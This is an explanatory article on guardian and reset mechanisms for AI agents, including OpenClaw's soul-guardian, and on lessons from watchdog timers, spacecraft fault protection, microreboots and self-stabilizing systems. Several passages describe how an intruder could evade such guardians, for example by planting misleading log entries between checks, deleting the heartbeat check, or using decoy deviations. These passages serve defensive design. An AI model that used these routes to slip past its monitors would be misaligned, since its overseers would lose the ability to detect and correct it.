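# Reset and guardian mechanisms that return AI agents to a defined configuration: how they are designed and how they fail

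## What is a guardian mechanism, and what are its parts?

A guardian mechanism is a supervisory system that monitors an AI agent, compares it with a stored description of its correct condition, and acts to restore that condition when the two differ. Depending on the design, it restarts the agent, overwrites an altered file, returns the agent to an earlier saved state, or cuts it off from other systems until somebody has repaired it. Engineers used such mechanisms long before there were AI agents, such as timers that restart a hung computer. AI agents complicate the comparison because much of what determines their behaviour is text that they rewrite as they work. A difference from the stored description can therefore be a malfunction, an intrusion, or a normal result of the agent's work.

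An AI agent is a language model (or another learned policy) that acts through tools over many steps, together with its instructions, memory and working files. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the tool calls, stores the agent's state and can stop the agent. The guardian is another system, separate from the agent, and does not need to contain any AI. A short script that compares files can be enough.

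The term "guardian agent" is broader than "guardian mechanism" as used here. IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) credits the market-research firm Gartner with coining it. Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2028, 40% of chief information officers would demand guardian agents to track, oversee or contain the results of AI agents' actions. Gartner (2025) divides guardian agents by use. Reviewers check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use, monitors track actions so that a person or another AI can follow up, and protectors adjust or block actions and permissions while the agent runs. None of these has to restore anything. Even the most advanced phase in Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* consists of detecting and shutting down rogue AI, which ends a run without repairing what went wrong. For example, a guardian agent may stop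 another agent from sending a bad email but leave the corrupted note that led it to write the email.

### The layers of an agent's state

Many agents start each task with no state from earlier ones, because the harness discards it after they answer. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys agents whose behaviour depends on state built up in earlier sessions. An instruction to restore such an agent to how it was is ambiguous, because its state is stored in several layers.

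The bottom layer is the model weights, which are numbers fixed in training that normally stay the same while the agent works. The next layer is the instructions and configuration files that define the model's role and what it may do. Long-term memory holds notes the agent writes for its own later use. The current conversation contains the user's messages, the model's output and the tool results. Working files include the code or documents the agent edits. The last layer is outside the agent and includes the emails it has sent, the orders it has placed and the records it has deleted on someone else's server.

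Ding and colleagues also count permissions, credentials, lists of open tasks and the conditions that trigger an action as persistent state. They separate external commitments from the agent's internal records but want each commitment to remain traceable to the record that authorised it. One of their examples of a commitment is a half-completed purchase, which even a complete copy of the agent's memory would not contain.

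OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, stores most of these layers as plain text. Its documentation page *Agent workspace* describes a folder in which SOUL.md sets persona, tone and boundaries, AGENTS.md gives operating instructions, MEMORY.md holds curated long-term memory, and a dated file holds each day's running log. Configuration, credentials and session transcripts are stored outside that folder. The template in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* includes this message to the agent: "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity". The model's weights stay the same between sessions, so anyone who edits one of these files changes the agent in every later session.

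The agent itself often makes legitimate changes to its files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's account of running several OpenClaw agents, describes agents that install tools they need, fix bugs they encounter and write down what they learn. OpenClaw's own set-up procedure has the agent fill in its identity file on the first run and then delete the file containing the first-run instructions. A guardian that took its reference copy before set-up finished would later detect a changed file and a missing one, even though nothing was wrong.

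Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found that research on agents' persistent state concentrates on accumulating and retrieving it, with much less on governing or recovering it. They call rollback the rarest capability. They note that their collection is a scoped map rather than a census, so the imbalance is approximate.

### Deviations, faults, errors and failures

The canonical state is the configuration, or set of configurations, that the guardian treats as correct. The baseline is the stored and approved copy or description of it. A deviation is any difference between the agent's observed state or behaviour and the canonical state, whatever its cause. The definition leaves the cause open because nobody has determined it at the moment of detection, whereas everyday words such as "malfunction" or "compromise" imply one.

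Dependability engineering, the study of how systems can deliver service that people can justifiably trust, has a finer vocabulary for causes and effects. The standard version is in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). It defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a later failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

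Suppose a coding agent relies on a testing tool with a bug that makes it report that tests passed when they could not start. The agent writes in its long-term memory that the payments module passes its tests. That false note is an error, but it has not yet harmed anyone. It leads to a failure two weeks later, when the agent consults the note and releases the module, which charges customers twice. The tool's wrong report was already a failure of the tool and, from the agent's side, an external fault, which is how Avižienis and colleagues describe failures spreading from one component to the next. The agent might instead have rerun the tests for some other reason and overwritten the note before the release, and many errors disappear in this way before they affect anyone.

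The distinction affects what a guardian can detect and what a reset can fix. A guardian that inspects stored state can catch the false note during the two weeks when it is only an error, whereas one that watches behaviour can't detect it until the release. Resetting the memory to an earlier copy removes the error by deleting the note, but the tool still has its bug, so the agent will write the same note again after the next test run. Avižienis and colleagues separate error handling, which cleans up the state, from fault handling, which deals with the cause. They treat an error that comes back after a rollback as a sign that the fault is not intermittent.

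Some deviations involve no fault in the agent. If a user asks for shorter answers and the agent edits SOUL.md to match, the file no longer equals the baseline, but any fault is in the baseline. Under the 2004 scheme, a specification can itself be faulty, which is why failures "can be subjective and disputable".

Avižienis and colleagues divide human-made faults by objective into malicious and nonmalicious ones, and call a malicious external fault an attack. For agents, it is useful to define an attack slightly more broadly, as any deviation that an adversary causes on purpose, so that the term includes a harmful add-on that someone installs in good faith. The security company SentinelOne reports in *ClawSec* that researchers found more than 200 malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, published within a few days and all posing as useful ones. A benign failure is a deviation caused by a bug, a model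 error, a broken tool or bad luck, with no adversary involved.

Attacks and benign failures overlap in practice, because an attack usually exploits a vulnerability, which is typically an unintentional programming mistake. A person's objective distinguishes an attack from a benign failure, and that objective is not part of the agent's state. The same altered line in SOUL.md could come from the owner, the agent's own misjudgement or an intruder. The right response depends on the source, since an intruder who still has the password can make the change again after a reset. Telling these sources apart is a hard problem for a guardian.

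### The five stages

Every mechanism of this sort goes through the same stages, though a given design may pass through one of them without doing anything.

1. Define the correct state. Somebody decides which layers count, what they should contain and who may change that, and saves the result as the baseline.
2. Observe. The guardian reads the agent's files, actions or outputs, continuously or at intervals. Whatever it does not read, it cannot correct.
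3. Decide. It compares what it has read with the baseline and picks a response, which may be to do nothing, to alert a person or to intervene.
4. Restore. Usually this means a reset, any action that discards current state in favour of the baseline or an earlier state. A saved copy from which work can resume is a checkpoint, and a reset to a checkpoint is a rollback. The guardian may also quarantine the agent, cutting it off from other components during examination or repair.
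5. Readmit. The restored agent gets its permissions, its tasks and its contact with other agents back, either after some test or at once.

The third stage can go wrong in several ways. According to Avižienis and colleagues, detecting mechanisms can fail in two ways: the false alarm, a signal when nothing has failed, and the unsignaled failure. A false reset, which is a reset of an agent that was behaving legitimately or would have recovered unaided, is a wider category than a false alarm because it includes cases in which the guardian correctly detects an error. In the example of the coding agent, a rollback an hour before the agent would have rerun its tests and found the error itself removes the error, but perhaps also a day of good work.

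### A small deployed example: soul-guardian

A program called soul-guardian performs these stages for OpenClaw agents and is simple enough to follow completely. Prompt Security, a SentinelOne company, publishes it as part of a security suite. The project's description, Prompt Security's *ClawSec*, describes the suite as protection against malicious instructions and drift. OpenClaw users can get soul-guardian from ClawHub, a registry of add-ons. The entry for version 0.0.5, ClawHub's *soul-guardian*, shows about 3,000 downloads. Tessl's *soul-guardian* documents the later version 0.0.9, which keeps the same modes and commands and adds instructions for verifying the download.

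The owner first runs `init`, which stores approved copies of the protected files. The program compares files using SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. Each later check recomputes the fingerprints and prints nothing if they match.

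If the fingerprints differ, the file's name determines which of three modes applies. In restore mode the program puts the approved copy back and raises an alert, in alert mode it only raises the alert, and in ignore mode it does nothing. The alert gives the expected and found fingerprints and points to a saved line-by-line comparison. Restores use atomic writes, which replace the file in a single step, so a crash cannot leave SOUL.md partly written. The command `watch --interval 30` repeats the check every 30 seconds.

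Set against the layers of state, the default settings cover rather little:

| Layer | Where OpenClaw keeps it | soul-guardian's default |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Outside the workspace | No check |
| Instructions | SOUL.md, AGENTS.md | Restore and alert |
| Identity | IDENTITY.md | Alert only |
| Configuration and credentials | Outside the workspace | No check |
| Long-term memory | MEMORY.md, USER.md | Alert only |
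| Daily logs | Dated files in the memory folder | Ignore |
| Current conversation | Session database outside the workspace | No check |
| Working files | Elsewhere in the workspace | No check |
| Outside effects | Other people's systems | No check |

The line between the state that a rollback restores and the state it leaves unchanged can be called the recovery boundary. Here it encloses two files, and the daily log is outside it. Leaving the log out is sensible in one respect, because the agent is supposed to write to it and a guardian that kept restoring it would make the agent useless. But an intruder can use the log to get around the guardian. Suppose one alters SOUL.md just after a check, and the agent, working from the altered text, writes a misleading entry in the day's log. Soul-guardian repairs SOUL.md within 30 seconds, but the entry stays, and OpenClaw recommends that the agent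 read today's and yesterday's logs at the start of every session. Because the agent never stopped running, there is no readmission test that might catch the entry.

To accept an intended change, the owner runs `approve` with the file's name and a note, and the current version becomes the new baseline. The program also keeps a hash-chained log, in which each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it. Editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on, and the command `verify-audit` finds the break. IT Brew reports that Gartner's analysts want a stronger version of this for guardians in general, with immutable, timestamped logs of what guardians do, because supervisory agents can introduce errors of their own.

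The guardian is less separate from the agent than it looks, because the recommended set-up puts the check in HEARTBEAT.md as an instruction that the agent carries out and reports on to the user. That file is in alert mode, and an intruder who deletes the instruction also deletes the step that would have raised the alert. Running `watch` as its own process, or scheduling the check through the operating system, avoids the problem. The default policy is also somewhat out of date. It lists a separate TOOLS.md, in alert mode, for the agent's notes on its tools, but OpenClaw's current documentation puts those notes in a section of AGENTS.md, which soul-guardian restores. As a result, soul-guardian removes a new note about a local tool at the next check unless somebody has approved it.

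Prompt Security acknowledges that the program cannot prove who made a change. The name in the log is whatever label was supplied with the command, which the documentation calls "best-effort metadata." Prompt Security also says the program offers no protection against an attacker who controls both the workspace and the directory that holds the baselines. That directory is inside the workspace by default, though the documentation recommends moving it out.

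ClawHub's security reviews add a limit that the publisher's list omits. ClawHub's *soul-guardian* (2026), an audit dated 1 May 2026, notes that the program will overwrite an edit that the owner intended but did not approve, which is a false reset. According to the registry's scan of version 0.0.5, the program will also restore any malicious text in the approved copies. An owner who installs soul-guardian after an intruder has edited SOUL.md, and runs `init` without reading the file, records the intruder's version as correct. If the owner later repairs the file by hand, the next check restores the intruder's version.

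## What do watchdogs and self-healing computer systems teach about automatic resets?

Hardware used mechanisms similar to soul-guardian's 30-second file check much earlier. Engineers who build motor controllers, space probes and telephone exchanges have had to restart machines that nobody can reach in time. They have learned much about what should trigger a restart, what its drawbacks are, and when to stop trying.

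### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a circuit that restarts a computer when its software stops sending regular signals that it is still running. For example, it might restart a controller that must send a motor new instructions every five milliseconds.

1. The software loads a counter with a number, say 10,000, that takes five milliseconds to run down to zero.
2. The counter runs down on its own, whatever the software is doing.
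3. Each time the software completes its loop, it reloads the counter. Engineers call this kicking the watchdog, and it works as an "I am alive" signal.
4. If the software hangs, the reloads stop and the counter reaches zero. This is the timeout.
5. The timeout signal puts the outputs into a safe state, for example by cutting power to the motor.
6. The circuit resets the processor, and the software starts again from the beginning.

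Simple watchdogs skip the fifth step. Others use a second timer to delay the reset so the computer can save a record of what it was doing.

A watchdog circuit has to be independent of the software it restarts. Ganssle's *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* gives the example of Clementine, a spacecraft that had just spent two months mapping the Moon. On 7 May 1994 its processor locked up, probably because of a software crash, and fired one or more thrusters while it was hung. The designers had foreseen runaway thrusters and written a timeout to shut them off, but the timeout was part of the same software and hung with it. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. A hardware reset finally worked, but by then the fuel was nearly gone and the rest of the mission was lost. The team had not used the processor's built-in watchdog, although they later noted that a simple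 one might not have caught this failure. Soul-guardian's recommended set-up has the same flaw on a smaller scale, because the agent itself runs the check.

A crashed program can also keep kicking the watchdog by accident. For example, a bug that repeatedly writes the same value to every memory location will also reload the watchdog's counter. A windowed watchdog makes this less likely by accepting a kick only within a set period, so a kick that comes too early causes a reset just as a late one does. Ganssle reasons that a crashed program will probably run too fast or too slow. He also recommends that the software kick the watchdog only after completing several unrelated tasks. For instance, each stage of the main loop can add a fixed amount to a running total, and the program kicks the watchdog only if the total is right. The *In Compliance Magazine* article *Implementing Robust Watchdog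 Timers for Embedded Systems* describes a further development, the challenge-response watchdog, which sends the processor a question and requires the right answer. These designs all check whether the program is running its code in the right order and at the right speed, but not whether its results make sense.

Fast resets can hide the fault that triggers them. Ganssle describes a product, with several thousand units in use, that seemed to respond more and more slowly. An electrical fault was crashing its software up to several thousand times per second. The watchdog restarted the software each time, so the processor spent most of its time resetting. Nobody had noticed because the product gave no sign of the resets. Ganssle advises adding a warning light and saving a record of each timeout. Some designers also count the resets and stop restarting the system after a fixed number.

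### The command-loss timer

Spacecraft carry a type of watchdog timer that operators reset from Earth. NASA's *Chapter 11*, part of an online course on spaceflight, describes this command-loss timer as a countdown that returns to a preset value, such as a week, whenever a command arrives. If the countdown reaches zero, the onboard software treats the receiver or something connected to it as failed and begins switching to backup hardware.

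Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the full sequence that Cassini, the Saturn orbiter run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), followed whenever it went several days without a command. It first entered safe mode, a predictable low-power configuration with nonessential equipment switched off, and pointed its main antenna at the Sun. It then waited 15 hours for controllers to make contact. If they could not, it swapped radio components group by group, waiting five to seven hours after each group, and finally switched to its second main computer and started over. The first command it received ended the sequence and left the spacecraft in whatever configuration had worked.

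The long waits make sense because a broken receiver is only one possible cause of silence. Morgan also lists a failed antenna on Earth, in which case nothing is wrong with the spacecraft. A false alarm loses some observing time and triggers a few hardware swaps that controllers can reverse. An AI agent could have a similar timer that reduces its permissions when its human supervisors have been out of contact for too long. Like Cassini's timer, it would test only whether anybody could still correct the agent, not whether the agent was working properly.

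JPL's other fault responses follow several rules that a guardian's designer could borrow:

- A monitor can require several bad readings in a row before it triggers a response, so that a momentary glitch does not cause one.
- A response switches itself off after its last action, so a stuck sensor cannot keep it running forever. The command-loss response is the exception, since it exists for the situation in which no person can take over.
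- The spacecraft handles only faults that controllers could not deal with in time, and leaves diagnosis to them. Cassini's signals took over an hour to reach Earth.
- During a critical event that cannot be repeated, such as a planetary encounter, completing the event comes before the safety of the spacecraft.

Two of JPL's assumptions carry over less well to AI agents. Its rules usually don't require protection against sabotage, and JPL assumes that faults happen one at a time, so that any further alarms during a response are symptoms of the original fault. An intruder could exploit the second assumption by causing a minor deviation to keep the guardian busy while carrying out the real attack.

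### Crash-only software

A watchdog restarts a whole computer, which is wasteful when only one part of a large web service is faulty. Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, proposed building such services from components that stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. Every system eventually crashes, so it needs working recovery code anyway, and an orderly shutdown procedure adds code that can contain more bugs. Running the recovery code at every start also tests it constantly. In what Candea and Fox call a casual comparison, Windows XP restarted in 48 seconds after a crash and 61 seconds after a clean shutdown.

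The design depends on conditions that ordinary programs often fail to meet. The off switch has to be outside the component and use none of its code, like an operating-system command that kills a process. All important data has to be in separate stores, such as databases, that can themselves survive a crash. Every call from one component to another needs a time limit. If the caller gets no answer in that time, it reports the unresponsive component to a recovery program, which can restart it.

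Requests also have to carry enough context for a fresh copy of the component to take them over, and most need to be idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Looking up a price is idempotent, but placing an order is idempotent only if the service can recognise a duplicate. Candea and Fox suggest undoing operations that cannot safely be repeated, compensating for them, or accepting the inconsistency.

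Some designers supplement heartbeats with progress counters, which record how much work each component has completed. They prefer to keep these counters in the databases and messaging systems that the component uses, because a counter inside a faulty component is less trustworthy.

### Why fast recovery matters

The case for fast recovery rests on a formula. If MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recover, then the share of time that a system is available is

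availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR).

A service that runs for 1,000 minutes between failures and takes 10 minutes to recover is available 1,000/1,010 of the time, or 99.0%. If it recovers in 0.1 minutes (six seconds), its availability rises to 1,000/1,000.1, or 99.99%. That cuts yearly downtime from about 87 hours to about 53 minutes, though the service fails just as often. To get the same improvement with 10-minute recoveries, its developers would have to make failures a hundred times rarer, which is usually much harder.

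For an agent, recovery time should include the time spent redoing lost work. Suppose a coding agent fails once every 1,000 minutes and restarts in six seconds, but each restart discards two hours of work. Its effective recovery time is 120.1 minutes, and its availability is about 89%. A faster restart would hardly change that figure, but saving work more often would. The formula also counts all running time as working time, so an agent that spends a day doing the wrong task has perfect availability for that day.

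### The microreboot experiment

Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, in *Microreboot*, put the crash-only design to the test in 2004. They adapted an auction site modelled on eBay so that they could restart any of its small components while the rest kept running, which they called a microreboot. With 500 simulated customers using the site, they measured these average recovery times:

| What restarts | Recovery time |
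|---|---|
| One component | 0.41 to 0.60 seconds |
| Group of five interdependent components | 0.83 seconds |
| Web interface | 1.03 seconds |
| Whole auction application | 7.70 seconds |
| Server process, including the application | 19.08 seconds |

The difference for customers was larger than the difference in restart times, because most of the site stayed up during a microreboot. Restarting the server process caused an average of 3,917 failed requests, while a microreboot caused 78. Part of the gap arose because customers' session data, such as a half-completed bid, survived a microreboot but not a process restart in this configuration. Candea and colleagues also tried keeping that data on separate machines, where it would survive either kind of restart, but each request then took 70 to 90% longer.

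The researchers injected 26 kinds of fault, including deadlocks, memory leaks and corrupted data. For 19 of them, the site needed at most a microreboot to start serving customers again, and two of those faults cleared by themselves. The others needed a larger restart, a database repair or, in one case, only the automatic removal of a damaged record.

In four of the 19, the experimenters had replaced a correct value with a false one that looked valid, for example by swapping two users' identification numbers. A microreboot got the site running again but left false entries in the database, which somebody often had to repair by hand. Candea and colleagues call this resuscitation rather than recovery. The false note about the payments module in the previous section is the same type of error, and a restarted coding agent would be running again with the note still in place.

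Such errors were also the hardest to detect. A simple detector looked for error codes and words such as "failed" in the pages the site returned. To catch a changed bid amount, the experimenters also had to send every request to a known-good copy of the site and compare the two answers.

### How many false alarms a cheap reset can tolerate

A cheap restart makes it reasonable to restart a component on mere suspicion. Candea and colleagues worked out how far this can go. Suppose that *n* false alarms occur for every real failure, and that every alarm triggers a microreboot. The *n* + 1 microreboots cause 78(*n* + 1) failed requests. A perfect detector combined with process restarts causes 3,917. The microreboots come out ahead as long as

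78(*n* + 1) < 3,917,

which holds up to *n* = 49. At that point 49 of every 50 alarms, or 98%, are false.

This result was calculated from measured averages, assuming instant detection, and the experimenters did not run the site with a detector that bad. The 98% is the share of alarms that are false, so a detector can reach it even when nearly all its checks are correct. For example, a guardian that checks an agent every 30 seconds makes 2,880 checks a day. If it raises 49 false alarms and catches one real failure that day, 98% of its alarms are false, but it is wrong on fewer than 2% of its checks of a healthy agent.

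The tolerable share of false alarms is 1 − *c*/*C*, where *c* is the loss from a reset and *C* is the larger loss from the alternative. On the auction site *c*/*C* was about one-fiftieth, which gives a tolerable share of about 98%, because the database kept the customers' bids and a microreboot interrupted less than a second of work. If resetting an agent loses an hour of work, and having a person diagnose and repair the problem takes the equivalent of two hours, the tolerable share falls to 50%. Anyone who cites the 98% figure in support of an aggressive guardian would need to show that its resets lose about as little work as a microreboot.

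When resets cause little disruption, it also makes sense to spend less time on diagnosis before trying one. On the auction site, 102 requests failed during the first second of a fault, more than failed because of an entire microreboot. Restarting the suspect component immediately was therefore no worse than spending that second on diagnosis, and it might fix the fault.

### Supervisors and restart limits

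*Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (Candea, Cutler and Fox, 2004) recommended restarting the smallest plausible set of components first and enlarging the set if the failure persists. The auction site's recovery program followed this approach, restarting single components first, then the web interface, the whole application, the server process and finally the operating system. It notified a person if none of these restarts worked or if it detected the same failure recurring.

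Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone switches, makes escalation a standard part of how programmers build systems. An Erlang program consists of many small processes, and some of them, called supervisors, do nothing but start other processes and restart them when they die. The programmer chooses which ones to restart:

- Under "one for one", the supervisor restarts only the process that died.
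- Under "one for all", it stops and restarts every process it supervises.
- Under "rest for one", it restarts the dead process and those that it started after that one.

The choice depends on whether the surviving processes rely on something that was lost when the other process failed. The same problem arises with groups of agents. If a guardian resets only a coding agent to its state an hour ago, a testing agent working with it may be left with notes on code that no longer exists. Resetting both would make them consistent again, but would also discard the testing agent's valid results.

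Each supervisor also limits how many restarts it performs in a given period, by default one in five seconds. If a second is needed within that time, the supervisor stops all of its processes and then itself. The supervisor above it treats this like any other failure and either restarts that whole branch of the program or, if it has reached its own limit, stops too. A fault that restarts cannot fix therefore moves up the hierarchy, usually within seconds, until a wider restart removes it or the whole program stops and somebody notices. The limit also helps prevent restart storms, in which the restarts themselves overload the system.

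### Resets on a schedule

Some resets happen without an alarm. In 1995 Yennun Huang and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories introduced the term "software rejuvenation" for deliberately stopping a program and restarting it in a clean state before it fails. Long-running programs often degrade as they leak memory or accumulate small numerical errors, and a planned restart at a quiet hour is less disruptive than a crash at a busy one. Candea and colleagues report that some of the largest US financial companies restarted their Java servers every day for this reason.

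Their auction site could be restarted in parts. When free memory fell below 35% of the total, a program restarted components one at a time until free memory exceeded 80%. It recorded which components released the most memory and restarted those first the next time. Over 30 minutes with deliberate memory leaks, this method caused 1,383 failed requests, compared with 11,915 when the experimenters restarted the whole server process.

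Rejuvenation helps only if the risk of failure grows with time since the last restart. If a program is as likely to fail in its first hour as in its hundredth, scheduled restarts add downtime without preventing failures.

Scheduled resets can also remove intruders nobody has detected. In 2000, Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov, computer scientists at MIT, published a design for this called proactive recovery. It applies to a service that runs as copies on separate machines and gives correct answers as long as fewer than a third of them are compromised. An intruder could reach that limit by taking over the machines one at a time over months. To counter this, a hardware watchdog on each machine periodically hands control to a small program in read-only memory, whether or not anything looks wrong. That program reboots the machine from write-protected code. The machine then replaces the cryptographic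 keys that an intruder might have stolen, compares its data with the other machines' data, and fetches correct versions of any parts that differ. The machines take turns so that the service keeps running.

The service can survive any number of break-ins over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the machines are compromised within any one short window. But a restored machine needs enough honest copies to check its state against. A self-stabilizing algorithm, which reaches correct behaviour from any starting state, could recover without them, but a single agent's memory usually has neither that property nor any independent copies. Rebooting the agent from clean code would therefore remove an intruder's program but not any text the intruder had left in the agent's memory.

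Microsoft began using an unconditional reset on its Bing search engine's chatbot in February 2023, soon after introducing the chatbot. Users had published long conversations in which it became hostile or, in one case, declared its love for a reporter. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and it limited each session to five turns, each made up of one question and one reply. After the fifth, the user had to clear the conversation and start a new one. This was effectively rejuvenation, and the condition for it probably held, since the trouble came mainly in long sessions. The reset also lost little, because a chatbot that answers questions has little work in progress.

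Microsoft raised the limit to six turns within days and to 30 by that summer. Agents that work for hours could not function under a limit like that, and developers have since turned to compaction. When a conversation approaches the maximum length the model can process, the harness has the model write a summary and continue from it. This preserves the work, but it is a much weaker reset, because a mistaken conclusion can pass into the summary without the context that would have shown it to be wrong.

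### What changes when the component is an AI agent

The harness is ordinary software, so all of this applies to it directly. If a tool call never returns or a process crashes, the heartbeat stops, and a restart often helps.

A model's own mistakes don't stop its heartbeat signal. An agent that has misunderstood its task keeps calling tools, writing files and reporting progress at its usual pace, so a windowed watchdog would not detect the mistake either. A progress counter would do little better, because an agent that is deleting the wrong files still completes many operations.

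Ratasich, Khalid and colleagues (2018), in *A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish components that stop when they fail from those that carry on and produce wrong output. The worst case is a Byzantine failure, in which different observers receive inconsistent output. Candea and Fox state that their design does not handle Byzantine failures or data errors, and they refer to established remedies such as running three copies and taking a majority vote. Voting works best when the copies fail independently. Three copies of one model that read the same misleading document may well make the same mistake, and the vote would then confirm it.

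The cause of an agent's failure is also more likely to survive the restart. A restart can cure ordinary software without removing the bug, because bugs that escape testing tend to cause failures only under special conditions, such as an unlucky order of events or a shortage of memory, and the restart clears those conditions. For an agent, the equivalent condition may be a false note in its memory, a web page with hostile instructions, or a confusing request that the user will send again. A restarted OpenClaw agent, for example, reads its recent logs when it starts up, so errors recorded there can carry over.

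Crash-only design makes this problem worse in one respect, because it moves important state out of the component and into stores that survive a reboot. Candea and colleagues acknowledge that the more state developers move out, the less a reboot can clean. Their design relies on the stores to repair bad data or at least detect it. A database can reject a negative item number, but a text file has no comparable rule to reject a false sentence about the payments module.

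An agent's work also differs from the short, independent requests that let microreboots cause little disruption. For long operations, Candea and colleagues suggest frequent checkpoints but warn that a checkpoint may preserve the fault along with the work. Many of an agent's actions are also not idempotent. If it crashes after sending an email but before recording that it was sent, the restarted agent may send it again.

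Finally, an agent given the same files and the same request may take a different course after a reset, because models usually choose each word partly at random. A second attempt can therefore succeed through luck alone, and the original failure is hard to reproduce. This randomness also weakens the comparison that worked best as a detector on the auction site, where the experimenters already had to allow for differences in timing. Two healthy copies of an agent could write quite different code for the same task, so a difference between them would be poor evidence that one had failed.

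Repeated resets can still help distinguish chance failures from failures whose cause survives a reset. Suppose an agent fails one attempt in five by chance, and one task in ten has a persistent cause, such as a bad note, that makes every attempt fail. If chance failures are independent, the probability of a persistent cause is 36% after one failure, 74% after a second and 93% after a third. After the third, another identical reset is unlikely to help, and the guardian would do better to examine the memory and inputs that the resets left in place, or to call a person.

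## What counts as the correct state, and who may change it?

A guardian that examines an agent's memory after repeated failures needs a definition of what the memory should contain. Designers use three kinds of definition. An exact snapshot is a stored copy that the agent's state must match. Invariants are statements that must always be true of the state, and any state that satisfies them all counts as correct. A permitted range of behaviour limits what the agent does, whatever its files contain.

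### One agent under three definitions

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers customers and may issue refunds of up to $100. The agent's instructions, including this limit, are in one file, and it writes notes on products and customers in another. A snapshot guardian compares both files with copies from Monday morning. An invariant guardian checks that the refund limit is $100 or less and that every note has a date and a ticket number. A range guardian looks at the refunds instead of the files and checks that none exceeds $100 and that the agent issues at most 20 an hour.

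| What happens | Snapshot | Invariants | Range of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent adds a true note that a kettle has a faulty lid | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| The agent adds a false note that kettle refunds need no proof of purchase | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts, unless refunds exceed 20 an hour |
| An intruder raises the limit in the instructions to $1,000 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts until a refund exceeds $100 |
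| The agent misreads a request and refunds 60 customers $20 each in an hour | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects from the 21st refund |
| The shop recalls the kettle, and the agent correctly refunds 60 customers in an hour | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects from the 21st refund |

None of the three definitions distinguishes the true note from the false one, since the snapshot guardian rejects both and the others accept both. The range guardian also responds the same way to the recall and the mistaken refunds. A designer can combine the definitions, using snapshots for instructions that should rarely change, invariants for memory, and ranges for actions in the outside world.

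The *workspace-integrity-guardian* in openclaw-superpowers, a snapshot guardian for OpenClaw, lacks that division. On its first run it fingerprints four files, including MEMORY.md, which the agent is supposed to keep adding to. Every Sunday at 03:00 it checks them again and asks the user to accept or restore whatever has changed. A file that has shrunk sharply gets a high-priority alert and a complete replacement gets a critical one, but for text added at the end, the guardian recommends that the user review and accept it. This ranking suits accidents, because a healthy agent mostly adds notes, but it is less suited to catching an intruder, who needs only to add a line.

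Limits on single actions miss deviations made up of several actions. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) describes behavioural drift as an agent continuing confidently from step to step while moving away from its initial goal, which is different from crashing or merely giving a wrong answer. Each mistaken $20 refund was within the shop agent's authority, so only a limit on the total could catch them. Where there is no total to limit, a person or another model has to judge whether each step still serves the original request, which is much harder to write as a rule.

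### Closure and convergence

Invariants define a set of correct states, so a system can keep changing and remain correct throughout. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra studied systems that return to such a set unaided. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, asked whether a group of machines could do this from any starting point when each machine sees only its neighbours. He called such a system self-stabilizing. Let *S* be the set of all possible states and *L* the set of legitimate ones. As long as no new fault occurs, a self-stabilizing system has two properties:

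- Closure: if a state is in *L*, every possible next step leads to another state in *L*.
- Convergence: from any state in *S*, every possible sequence of steps reaches a state in *L* after finitely many steps.

Dijkstra's example is a ring of machines that pass round a token, a permission that only one of them should have at a time. No machine stores the token itself. Each stores a number and can read the number of its left-hand neighbour, and the two numbers determine whether it has the token. With four machines, numbered 0 to 3, and four possible values, also 0 to 3, the rules are:

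- Machine 0 has the token if its number equals machine 3's. It passes the token on by adding 1 to its own number, with 3 going back to 0.
- Any other machine has the token if its number differs from its left-hand neighbour's. It passes the token on by copying that number.

One machine moves at a time, and any machine with a token may be next. In a legitimate state, exactly one machine has a token. In the state 2 2 2 2, machine 0 has it and changes its number to 3. The ring is now 3 2 2 2, and machine 1 has the only token because its number differs from machine 0's. It copies the 3, which gives the token to machine 2, and so on until the ring is 3 3 3 3 and machine 0 has the token again. Each of these states is legitimate, as closure requires.

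Now suppose a fault scrambles the numbers to 2 0 1 2, so that all four machines have a token:

| Move | Numbers of machines 0 to 3 | Machines with a token |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 0 1 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Machine 0 adds 1 | 3 0 1 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Machine 3 copies machine 2 | 3 0 1 1 | 1, 2 |
| Machine 2 copies machine 1 | 3 0 0 1 | 1, 3 |
| Machine 3 copies machine 2 | 3 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Machine 1 copies machine 0 | 3 3 0 0 | 2 |

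The ring is legitimate again after four moves. A different order of moves would produce different intermediate states but also end with a single token. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains that the ring can't lose its last token, because if machines 1 to 3 have no token, all four numbers must be equal, and then machine 0 has one.

The extra tokens disappear because only machine 0 can bring a new number into the ring. Machines 1 to 3 hold at most three different numbers, so at least one of the four values is missing from them. They can't go on copying forever without a move by machine 0, because each copy pushes a difference to the right until it disappears at the end. Machine 0 keeps counting up and eventually reaches a missing value. It can't move again until that value has been copied by machines 1, 2 and 3 in turn. All four numbers are then equal, and only machine 0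 has a token.

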